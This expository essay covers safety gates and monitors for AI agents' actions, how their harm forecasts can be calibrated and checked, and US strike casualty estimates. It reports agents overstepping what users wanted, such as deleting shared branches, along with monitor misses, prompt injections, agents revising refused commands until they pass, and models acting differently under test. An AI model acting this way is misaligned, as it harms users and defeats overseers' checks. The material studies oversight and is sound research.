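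In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The classifier would block this command because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. It should also block the deletion of the customer accounts if the engineer had asked the agent to "tidy up" the records. But it would not receive the results of the agent's database queries, so it could not detect that 300 of the accounts had unpaid refunds.

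A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, so a false alarm usually causes only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the session stops for a person to step in.

The second pass has a price, as Anthropic's tests show:

| | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real commands) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
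| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In the 52 real cases, Claude went beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every change did more harm than good. Anthropic considers the classifier arguably a step down for anyone who already checks each command carefully.

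This gate produces no harm estimate. The instruction to err towards blocking serves as its cut-off, and developers adjust it by changing the wording. Nobody can say what probability of harm this cut-off corresponds to. The gate's error rates are measured over many actions, so a company can use them to choose a gate, but an engineer can't use them to determine how risky one deletion is.

The Codex reviewer gets more information. According to OpenAI, it receives the agent's visible updates and tool results, though not its hidden reasoning, and can run read-only checks. Such a reviewer could query the database and find the refunds. But it is also exposed to any persuasive text the agent or an attacker has written. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on the cases of overstepping when given the same kinds of material. In Trębacz and colleagues' tests, the Codex reviewer refused 90.3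 percent of synthetic cases of overstepping and 99.3 percent of prompt injections in three attack categories. These results don't show which design is better, because the two companies used different cases, and Anthropic's cases of overstepping were real.

### A learned score with a cut-off chosen from data

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) derives a risk cut-off $\tau$ from how much harm the user will tolerate, for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian, trained on steps labelled harmful or safe, gives each proposed step a score $s$ between 0 and 1. If the score is at or below $\tau$, the step runs. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user or have the agent reconsider.

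The cut-off comes from *conformal risk control*, a statistical method that uses past cases with known labels. The user sets a harm budget $\alpha$, say 1 percent. The developers take $n$ labelled steps that played no part in training, and for each one record a loss of 1 if the step is harmful and would have run, and 0 otherwise:

$$L_i(\tau) = \ell_i \cdot \mathbb{1}\{s_i \le \tau\}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is 1 for a harmful step, and the second factor is 1 when the score is at or below the cut-off. Raising the cut-off can only let more harmful steps through. The method picks the highest cut-off that satisfies

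$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 labelled steps and a budget of 1 percent, the left side is at most 0.01 as long as no more than 9 harmful steps get through. The developers therefore raise the cut-off until just before a tenth harmful step would get through. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next step, which nobody has labelled yet, as a harmful step that gets through.

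The method guarantees that the next step's expected loss is at most $\alpha$ if the steps are *exchangeable*, meaning that the new step and the labelled ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new step is then no more dangerous on average than the others, so the limit on the average loss applies to it too. This guarantee holds even if the Guardian's scores are poor, but the method then sets a low cut-off and few steps run without help.

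The gate limits the share of all proposed steps that are both harmful and executed, which is easy to confuse with the share of executed steps that are harmful. If an agent proposes 1,000 steps and the gate runs 100 of them, 10 of which are harmful, the controlled share is 1 percent, but 10 percent of the executed steps are harmful. Feng and colleagues describe a 1 percent budget as keeping harm to 1 percent of "autonomous actions", which is a stronger guarantee than the formula provides. In their results on 150 harmful tasks, the agents rank differently on the two measures. Harmful executed steps made up 3.58 percent of all steps for AutoGLM, which ran without the gate, and 4.37 percent for CORA. But AutoGLM executed only 44 percent of its steps, while CORA executed 80 percent. Among executed steps, 5.34 percent of CORA's were harmful, compared with 6.42 percent of AutoGLM's.

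The Guardian's score is not a probability of harm, even though it lies between 0 and 1. In a test on 1,075 steps with a budget of 5 percent, the method chose a cut-off of 0.952, and 2.42 percent of the steps were harmful and executed. If the scores were probabilities, the gate would have allowed steps with a chance of harm as high as 95 percent. The scores probably run high partly because about half of the Guardian's training examples were harmful, far more than in normal use, and the training gave those examples extra weight. When Feng and colleagues removed a feature that stops on-screen text from overriding the user's goal, the cut-off for the same budget fell to 0.378. A cut-off is therefore meaningful only for one version of the system, and someone who saw a score of 0.6 on a prompt would not know whether to worry.

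### What breaks the promise

Exchangeability fails when the agent's work differs from the calibration runs. A gate calibrated on messaging and maps apps may be used on a banking app, or a software update may rearrange the buttons. An attacker who searches for harmful steps that score low also breaks it. The gate itself can cause a shift, because an agent that has just been refused may try actions that were rare in the calibration runs. Feng and colleagues offer a version that gives more weight to calibration steps from the apps now in use, but they don't claim that it restores the original guarantee.

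Wrong labels are harder to notice. The automated judge in the tests bases its verdict on the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed step, without knowing what happened next. When looking for an agent's mistakes, it is instructed to count the final confirmation of a payment as harmful in itself, and to answer "no" when evidence is insufficient. The guarantee applies to these verdicts, so if the labels catch only half of the harmful steps that run, a budget of 1 percent allows 2 percent.

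The guarantee also doesn't cover anything added after the calibrated rule. With the Diagnostician switched on at the same cut-off of 0.952, the share of steps that were harmful and executed rose from 2.42 to 5.67 percent, exceeding the budget, while the share of all steps that ran rose from 89.95 to 93.30 percent. All four percentages match whole-number counts out of the same 1,075 steps. By those counts, the Diagnostician released 36 steps that the Guardian would have held, and 35 of them were harmful.

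Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the average rate of harmful steps, and a mistyped message counts the same as an emptied bank account. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) describes a related problem with an agent that pays invoices. If an attacker's email occasionally changes the account number, a gate can let most of the altered payments through and still keep harmful payments below 1 percent overall, because the altered ones are rare. The paper proposes controlling risk separately for sensitive fields such as the payee and the amount. It uses the word "certificate" only when exchangeability holds or someone has recalibrated the gate. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies the method to an agent's whole run, after experiments in which calibrating on the final answer alone missed failures in earlier steps.

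### A cautious bound across rival theories

Conformal risk control needs labelled examples that resemble the next action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) address a different problem, that several theories may fit all the evidence so far and still disagree about whether the next action is harmful. They imagine a committee of wise people who each hold such a theory. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and a majority vote could overrule that person. If the committee instead adopts its highest forecast of harm, the true probability of harm can't exceed that forecast.

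A real committee would contain some wild theories, so the method weights each theory by its *posterior*, meaning how plausible it is given both its initial plausibility (the *prior*) and its fit with the data. It ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It then keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain:

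$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i \,\in\, \text{kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

The account deletion can serve as an example, with invented numbers:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are plain duplicates | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Some duplicates have refunds attached | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| The matching failed and most accounts are live | 0.02 | 0.95 |

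The ordinary weighted average is 6.8 percent, so a gate with a cut-off of 10 percent would allow the deletion. With $\kappa$ at 0.05, the method keeps the top two theories and the bound is 50 percent, so the gate blocks the deletion. With $\kappa$ at 0.01, it keeps all three and the bound is 95 percent. With $\kappa$ at 0.1, it keeps only the top theory and the bound is 1 percent, well below the average.

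Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\kappa$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, the bound holds at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. The result does not assume exchangeability, so the data can change as the agent acts. It does require the true theory to be among the candidates, and choosing $\kappa$ requires some idea of that theory's prior without knowing which theory it is. Their test had 1,024 equally likely candidates, so 95 percent assurance would require a $\kappa$ below about 0.00005.

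That test was a simple game in which the agent chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and the game "exploded" if a reward went over a limit. With $\kappa$ near 0, the gate rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but also kept the agent from earning much. With $\kappa$ near 1, the gate rarely stepped in and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a gate using the ordinary average, so the game gives little reason to prefer the cautious bound at settings where it is usable. The paper also shows how risk can add up across actions under any gate with a cut-off per action. If each of 25 actions has a 10 percent chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 93 percent.

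The result is an upper limit on the probability of harm, which is the right kind of number for a safeguard, but Bengio and colleagues list six problems to solve before it can work as one. For example, calculating the posteriors takes a lot of computation, some simple theory may wrongly predict harm from harmless actions no matter how much data is collected, and an agent might learn to find loopholes in the estimator.

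Later work has kept the weighting of theories and focused on the system that would do it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts, as an alternative to AI that pursues goals. LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, has since set out a formal safety case for a predictor trained only to estimate the probability of events. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the gate withholds a prediction if acting would raise the *log-odds* of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a set amount or more compared with abstaining. An increase in the chance of harm from 1 to 2 percent raises the log-odds by 0.70, but an increase from 50 to 51 percent raises them by only 0.04. The gate is therefore stricter when abstaining is nearly safe than when harm is already likely. The paper notes that the threshold needs separate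 analysis when abstaining is itself risky, as it would be for an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records.

### Scores against outcomes

Most tests of model-made scores check whether the scores rank items sensibly. *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for robots and other agents with bodies, had two language models rate the severity of hazards from 1 to 10. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical order. People then compared 30 pairs of hazards and agreed with the models about which was worse in 93.3 percent of them. This is good evidence for the ranking, although the hazards in each pair came from different severity levels, so the comparison left out the closest calls.

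Language models can sometimes estimate frequencies well enough to be useful. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models estimated how often an AI agent would succeed on cybersecurity tests, after seeing how other agents had done. Their calibration errors were 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. On one test, the panel's largest error was for an agent that did better than every agent it had been shown. A gate has the same difficulty when it scores an unusual command. Harm is also much harder to define than success on a test.

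Developers can convert a raw score into a probability by fitting a curve to past outcomes. In *NEXUS* (2026), Platt scaling, a common way to do this, cut the calibration error of a risk score for agents' plans by a factor of about 6.5. The calibrated score can be read as the frequency of unsafe plans, but only within a set of 428 synthetic cases.

An approver can have a well-calibrated risk score and still lack the information they need. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) examined agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household, at moments when an overseer could intervene or give up on the task. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, intervening was the best choice 46 percent of the time and quitting 48 percent. Platt scaling reduced one score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on that score did not improve, because rescaling leaves the cases in the same order.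 These scores predicted failed chores rather than harm, but the engineer with the deletion request has a similar problem. Even if they know that the chance of harm is 30 percent, they still don't know whether to narrow the command, take a backup first or refuse.

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of harm with what agents then did. The agent ran commands in a sandbox, and harm meant executing a command that broke a written policy. Using a log of 7,200 episodes and some reruns from saved states, the researchers forecast how often harm would occur under two gates that refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the live results. For one gate they forecast harm in 27.9 percent of episodes, and it occurred in 28.8 percent. For the other they forecast 15.8 percent, and it occurred in 16.5 percent. Both forecasts were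 slightly low but within the preregistered margin of 1.5 percentage points.

The agents all came from one family of open-weight models, and a mechanical checker decided what counted as harm. When Zhao and colleagues restored a saved state, they verified only the files, so they could have missed differences elsewhere in the system. The forecasts are also rates over many episodes, so a company could know that 28 percent of its agent's sessions will break a rule without knowing whether the deletion now waiting for approval would break one.

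## Why a harm forecast is hard to check against outcomes

Zhao and colleagues could compare their forecasts with outcomes because a program checked every command in the sandbox for violations. A company evaluating its live harm estimates has only its approval log and whatever damage has since come to light. That comparison can go wrong in several ways, and collecting more data fixes only some of them.

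### Calibrated forecasts that don't help

Written as a formula, calibration requires that, for every value $p$ that the forecaster uses,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{forecast} = p) = p$$

For forecasts of an amount, the equivalent condition is that strikes with an estimate of 5 casualties cause 5 on average.

A forecaster can meet this condition without being able to tell a dangerous action from a safe one. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates correctly between 100 percent and 0 percent, while another says 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first is any help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing forecasters by the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

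$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0 and the second 0.25.

The gap is much smaller when the event is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agent actions do harm, and three forecasters score all of them beforehand:

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every action | Yes | 0.0099 |
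| 20% for 50 actions, which include all 10 harmful ones, and 0% for the rest | Yes | 0.0080 |
| 0% for every action | No | 0.0100 |

A forecaster who always gives the base rate of 1 percent is calibrated but doesn't help an engineer tell harmful actions from harmless ones. With the forecasts in the second row, an engineer could check 50 requests and catch every harmful one. Yet the two forecasters' scores differ by only 0.0019, and a forecaster who always forecasts zero risk scores almost as well as the one who gives the base rate.

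This happens because always stating a base rate $b$ gives a Brier score of $b(1-b)$, which is tiny when $b$ is small. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that Brier scores give too much weight to questions with a high base rate. If a company tests its estimates on a mix of failed builds and deleted databases, the builds will largely determine the result. It should therefore score each kind of harm separately and compare the result with the score from always stating the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses the same benchmark to judge whether a forecast is useful. By that comparison, the second forecaster improves on the base rate by 19 percent.

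Recalibration corrects the probabilities but, as with Platt scaling, doesn't improve how well the forecasts separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can remove nearly all of the calibration error from the Brier score by replacing each forecast with the past frequency of the event after that same forecast. This method requires a record of outcomes. For example, if the record shows that deletions scored "2 out of 10" did harm 3 times in 100, the approval prompt can show a 3 percent chance of harm.

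### No harm in 300 approvals

Suppose an engineer has approved 300 deletions and none has done harm. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of harm, the chance of such a clean record would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, a harm rate of 1 percent is therefore right at the edge of what the record can rule out. In general, after $n$ trials without an event, the upper limit on its probability is about

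$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read about a complication rate of zero.

To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the engineer's company would need 30,000 approvals without harm. A large software company might collect that many, but an air force is unlikely to. The approvals also have to be independent tests, and 300 runs of one script on one database are closer to a single test. This can make the counts in AI developers' safety reports hard to use. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), an OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, each attempted up to 30 times. No limit can be calculated from a reported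 rate of 0 percent unless the number of tests is also given.

A clean record is also weak evidence for choosing between two low rates of harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers 520 tests without harm and two possible true rates, 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent. The clean result is 77 percent as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it should barely change anyone's view of which rate is correct.

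Trial runs designed to provoke harm can provide evidence faster. Another of Kaur's calculations uses illustrative numbers for a test that produces harm from 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. One clean result on that test provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts that produce harm once in a thousand tries. But someone has to design such trials, and the results show how a gate handles staged danger, not how often danger arises in daily work. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

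When harm occurs, developers need the same few cases for several purposes. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) examined a system that releases some cases without human review. To set a cut-off for a 10 percent limit, the method needed at least nine examples of the event it was meant to catch. The 31 cases set aside for this contained about seven such examples on average. Setting aside more cases would have left fewer for testing the cut-off.

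The upper limit from the rule of three is a poor substitute for a forecast. Suppose an agent has done 300 jobs of ten different steps each, with no harm. The limit for each step is 1 percent. Adding the ten limits gives 10 percent per job, even though 300 jobs without harm support a limit of 1 percent per job. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism can compound in this way. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the record with whatever else is known about the risk and using the full range of plausible rates. This gives a more realistic estimate, but an approver has to trust someone's judgement about what was known beforehand.

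### Refused actions have no outcomes

Suppose a gate receives 1,000 requests, approves 900 and refuses 100, and 9 of the approved actions do harm. Nobody knows what the refused actions would have done, so if the gate had approved everything, anywhere from 9 to 109 actions would have done harm. The harm rate for all requests could therefore be anything from 0.9 to 10.9 percent. The range would be just as wide with a million requests in the same proportions.

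A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, their study of bail decisions. Outcomes are missing most often for the highest harm forecasts, because those actions are the most likely to be refused. If an approval process refuses every action with a forecast above 30 percent, it produces no evidence on whether actions forecast at 60 percent would have caused harm 60 percent of the time or 6 percent.

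A company can use its log to test a stricter gate more easily than a looser one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this problem from consulting work on small loans. If a human officer had approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, the records showed whether the borrower had repaid. The records had no repayment outcome for loans that the officer had refused and the AI would have approved. If engineers have refused 5 percent of all requests and a proposed automatic gate would approve them, the gate's harm rate is uncertain by 5 percentage points.

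Training a new model on the approved cases alone can preserve old mistakes. If a gate wrongly refuses every database deletion, its log contains no successful deletions for the next version to learn from. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that testing credit models on approved applicants misrepresents the models' accuracy for all applicants.

The easiest response is to assume a limit on how much the odds of a bad outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases that look alike in the records, as Mansouri (2026) does in *Hidden Tails*. If the odds of harm for the 100 refused actions are at most ten times those for the approved ones, at most about 9 of the 100 would have done harm. If the odds are up to a hundred times as high, at most about 50 would have. The log can't show which limit is right, and a large difference is plausible because the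 gate is meant to refuse dangerous requests.

Lakkaraju and colleagues rely on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose one engineer approves 90 of every 100 requests and another approves 80. An analyst can take the lenient engineer's 90, remove the 10 with the highest harm estimates, and compare harm among the remaining 80 with harm among the strict engineer's 80. The comparison shows whether the estimates identify dangerous requests better than the strict engineer does, and it requires no guesses about unseen outcomes. It works only if the two engineers receive similar requests, and it gives no information about requests that both would refuse.

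To learn how many refused requests would have done harm, someone has to let a few through. Suppose a gate would block 1,000 requests, but a random 50 of them are allowed to run. If 10 of the 50 do harm, then about 200 of the 1,000 would have done so. Getting this estimate means allowing ten harmful actions, which may be acceptable when the harm is a misfiled document but not when the action is bombing a target. Similarly, doctors who withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest never learn whether the patient would have recovered. For uncertain cases of this kind, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened.

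Software offers a better option, because a company can often run a refused command on a copy of the system. Feng and colleagues set their cut-off using steps that were labeled whether or not the gate would have let them run. Zhao and colleagues could not tell from their log alone whether either gate was acceptable, because it did not include what the agent did after a refusal. When they restarted only the blocked episodes from saved states, they reached the same decisions as in live tests with half as many calls to the agent. A company has to save those states in advance, and it cannot use a copy of a database to observe the effects on customers waiting for refunds.

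The log must also record when harm happened. A stricter gate that would have stopped an agent at step 2 would have prevented a data leak at step 3, but not one at step 1. These two cases look the same in a log that records only that harm occurred. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the timing raised the highest harm rate consistent with the evidence by up to 2.5 times.

### Harm that nobody notices

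Approved actions do have outcomes, but people may not find out about them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 approved actions do harm and someone notices 10. The observed rate is

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{share noticed} = 10\% \times 0.1 = 1\%$$

Suppose 10 percent of approved actions cause harm, but people notice only one harm in ten. The log will then record harm for about 1 percent of actions, so a forecast of 1 percent will look calibrated and a correct forecast of 10 percent will look ten times too high. A developer who recalibrates the correct forecast against the log will make it worse. Unnoticed harm also affects the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate at about 1 percent after 300 approvals without harm. If people notice only one harm in ten, 300 approvals with no known harm mean the true rate could still be about 10 percent.

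A harm forecast is even harder to check when it affects how closely people look for harm. For example, two groups of actions might both have a true harm rate of 10 percent, but one is labelled "high risk" and the other "low risk". Staff inspect every high-risk action afterwards and find all the harm. For the low-risk group, they rely on complaints, which reveal only one in ten cases of harm. The recorded harm rates are then 10 percent and 1 percent, so the labels seem to predict harm well even though the true rates are the same.

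This problem affects counts of civilian deaths and has long affected drug safety. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reported no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators advise companies not to use voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

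A random audit avoids both problems if the auditors search every selected case equally hard and don't know its harm estimate. If they investigate 50 of the 1,000 actions and find harm in 5, they will correctly estimate the harm rate at 10 percent. But a sample that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 22 percent, and each case may take hours to investigate. The auditors also need access to information the agent didn't have. If they check only the database that the agent cleaned up, they will miss the refunds in the finance department's records.

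Auditors can also choose cases deliberately instead of at random. Mansouri hid known loan repayments and then revealed some of them, starting with those that could most change the estimate of a predictor's worst errors. Revealing about 16 percent of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty about those errors, compared with 16 percent when the cases were chosen at random. An audit of agent actions might similarly start with those that could have caused the largest losses. The harm rate among cases chosen this way is not the overall rate, so a company that also wants to estimate the overall rate needs a random sample too.

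### Revising a plan until it passes

When people choose the option with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option's value falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is still 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) first published this figure as 0.22 and later corrected it.

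With harm estimates the chosen number is a low one, and a cut-off does the choosing. Suppose a strike would truly cause 10 casualties, each estimate of it has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3, and the cut-off is 7. An estimate passes if it is at least one standard deviation too low, which happens 16 percent of the time. If planners revise the plan in ways that change the estimate but not the real harm, and they can try four times, the chance that at least one estimate passes is

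$$1 - (1 - 0.159)^4 \approx 0.50$$

The estimates that pass average 5.4. A commander who sees only the final version therefore reads an estimate of about 5 for a strike that will cause 10, even though each estimate was honest and unbiased.

Many revisions reduce harm. Using a smaller bomb beside the apartment building would endanger fewer residents, but choosing a different density figure for the same street would only lower the estimate. The final estimate alone doesn't show which kind of revision was made. AI agents make the problem more pressing because they can rewrite a refused command many times in a minute. Limiting the number of tries helps only a little, since an agent allowed three tries would still pass 40 percent of the time.

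Recording revisions helps much more. If the commander can see all four estimates and knows that the real danger hasn't changed, the sensible figure is their average, which falls below 7 only 2 percent of the time. This requires planners to log every version, including abandoned ones, and some will be tempted to experiment before opening the official form. The benefit also shrinks if the errors aren't independent, since four scores from one model may all contain the same mistake.

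Alternatively, someone else could estimate the final plan's harm once, without seeing the earlier figures. Half of the plans in the example reach this check and 16 percent of those pass it, so 8 percent of all plans get through. The check also delays good plans, since a strike with a true harm of 5 would fail it a quarter of the time.

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to move each estimate towards what is normal for similar cases. Suppose past strikes of this type caused 10 casualties on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Given an estimate of 6 and the same error as before, the adjusted figure is

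$$10 + \frac{4^2}{4^2 + 3^2}\,(6 - 10) \approx 7.4$$

The strike now exceeds the cut-off. But this adjustment depends on knowing how many casualties similar strikes caused. If investigators missed most of them, the adjustment will pull the estimate towards a number that is too low.

### Averages, worst cases and totals

An action that is certain to do 5 units of harm has the same expected harm as one with a 1 percent chance of doing 500. After 100 actions of the first kind, a company has seen 500 units of harm and can easily check its forecast. After 100 of the second kind, there is a 37 percent chance that it has seen none, and it may conclude that its estimate of 5 was far too high.

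A company that cares about disasters can also ask for the *conditional value-at-risk*, which Mansouri studies. This is the average loss across a chosen percentage of cases, counting from the worst. For the worst 5 percent, it is 5 for the first action and 100 for the second, because one-fifth of the second action's worst cases bring a loss of 500 and the rest bring none. The result depends on the percentage someone chooses, and for the worst 1 percent the second action's figure is 500. The estimate also depends on the rare outcomes for which there is least data.

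A cut-off for each action doesn't limit the total harm. A thousand approvals with an expected harm of 0.5 each add up to an expected harm of 500, even though each is far below a cut-off of 7. The expected total is the same whether or not the failures are connected, but connected failures can make a much larger total more likely. Suppose each action has a 0.5 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. If the failures are independent, about five actions will go wrong, and the total will usually be near 500. If all thousand actions rely on one backup that has a 0.5 percent chance of being corrupt, the total will almost always be 0 but could be 100,000.

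A rate per action can also hide harm. One data leak in an episode of 10 actions is a rate of 10 percent, but if the agent also reads 990 harmless files, the rate falls to 0.1 percent. *G-CARB* (2026) therefore checks whether harm has occurred anywhere in the episode so far. This also catches a two-step leak, in which the agent reads a private file and later sends its contents to someone outside. But each episode then counts as only one trial, so 300 episodes without harm support a limit of 1 percent per episode, no matter how many actions they contain.

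The direct remedy for accumulated harm is a total budget. With a budget of 50 units a month, the gate allows 100 actions at 0.5 units each and then sends every further request to a person. Useful work may have to wait because less useful work came first, and a manager must decide whether agents share a budget and when it resets. The budget counts only forecast harm, so if the estimates are half of what they should be, the gate will let through 100 units of harm before the budget runs out.

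## How strike forecasts compare with recorded civilian deaths

The US military has years of collateral damage estimates and has investigated many of the strikes that followed, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of the estimates with the findings. In 2018 Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, and his co-author Goodman wrote in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* that the formal estimation process had "never been calibrated with real world data". They thought a check might find that it overestimates harm in some cases and underestimates it in others. Overestimates lead commanders to give up strikes they could have made safely, and underestimates lead them to approve strikes they might have refused.

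Eight years earlier, in 2010, a study that Lewis co-wrote for the Joint Staff had already called for testing the estimation tools against real-world data. When Defense Daily asked why this hadn't happened, Lewis said that no office was responsible for such work and nobody had set aside money for it. The Pentagon had also released nothing on how well its estimation software, DCiDE, performs.

### The database that could have allowed a check

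The best opportunity to test the estimates came in August 2022, with the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*. Its objectives for planning, targeting, misidentification and data include a shared database but no test of the estimates. The database was meant to hold records of operations, whether or not anyone had reported civilian harm, and the findings of later investigations. If those records had included the estimates, an analyst could have compared forecasts with outcomes for thousands of strikes.

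The database was due to come into use on October 1, 2025, but the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the Army had stopped paying for it. In February 2025, two senior officials had proposed cutting back or abolishing much of the programme. The Secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the work had already stopped. Staff had left or moved to other jobs, and as of September 2025 the steering committee had not met since December 2024. By the end of September, the military had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives.

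Federal law still requires a policy on civilian casualties and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that the department complies with the law on the Center because the Center still has full-time staff. The inspector general did not accept this, because the law also gives the Center specific tasks, several of which the database was meant to support. The Intercept (2026) reported that on the day the findings came out, the top US commander in the war with Iran said the military had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools.

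### Under 1 percent, or one in five

Nobody has matched forecasts with outcomes, so the nearest evidence is how often strikes harm civilians at all. *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, by the law professor McNeal, gives the most favourable figures. It reports that fewer than 1 percent of pre-planned operations that followed the method caused civilian casualties. In 70 percent of the operations that did, someone had failed to identify the target correctly, and in 22 percent a weapon had malfunctioned. In the remaining 8 percent, the commander had expected civilian casualties and judged that the military advantage justified them.

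These figures provide little evidence of whether the estimates are accurate. The estimate leaves out misidentification and malfunction, so 92 of every 100 incidents had causes it was not meant to cover. The commander had accepted a forecast of harm in only the other 8, and McNeal doesn't report whether the toll matched it. The three shares add up to 100 percent, which leaves no category for civilians whom nobody noticed near a correctly identified target.

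*The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017), an investigation for the New York Times, found that about one in five of the airstrikes it examined in northern Iraq had killed civilians. The US-led coalition's own data for Iraq showed 89 strikes that killed civilians out of more than 14,000, or one in 157. Khan and Gopal chose three areas that Islamic State (ISIS) had held: the small town of Shura, the centre of Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood in eastern Mosul. They went from house to house with satellite images, looking for every airstrike from the period of ISIS control and excluding damage from ground combat and later demolitions. They found 103 strikes. For each one, they interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and checked reported deaths with local officials.

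| | Strikes counted | Evidence of harm | Share that harmed civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNeal | Pre-planned US operations that followed the method | Interviews, training materials, released and leaked documents | Under 1% (deaths or injuries) |
| Coalition | All its strikes in Iraq from August 2014, including artillery | Video, crew reports and the outside allegations it accepted | 0.6% (deaths) |
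| Khan and Gopal | All 103 airstrikes found in three areas, up to December 2016 | Site visits, witnesses, local officials, satellite images | About 20% (deaths) |

### Where the gap comes from

The kind of strike explains some of the gap between the first row and the third. McNeal's *Guest Post* for the website Lawfare explains that the favourable figures exclude close air support, the more dangerous strikes in which aircraft help troops in an emergency. In Afghanistan, a special operations command noticed that these strikes were more likely to harm civilians when the target was a walled compound, and after its commander restricted them, the number of incidents fell sharply. But the coalition counted every kind of strike and still arrived at one in 157, so the kind of strike can't explain the gap between the second row and the third.

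Location could explain more of it, because bombs in a crowded neighbourhood are more likely to kill civilians than bombs in open country. In the survey, 13 of 40 strikes in Qaiyara killed civilians, compared with roughly one in eight in the other two areas combined. In Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), Khan said most civilians had already left Shura when the bombs fell.

This explanation has a limit, though. At a rate of one in five, 445 strikes would produce the coalition's 89 deadly ones. Location could therefore explain the whole gap only if no more than about 445 of the 14,000 strikes hit areas like those in the survey and the rest killed nobody. Khan counted about 450 strikes that the coalition labelled as near Qaiyara alone. That label covers a whole district, including its countryside, but Mosul and several other Iraqi cities were also heavily bombed.

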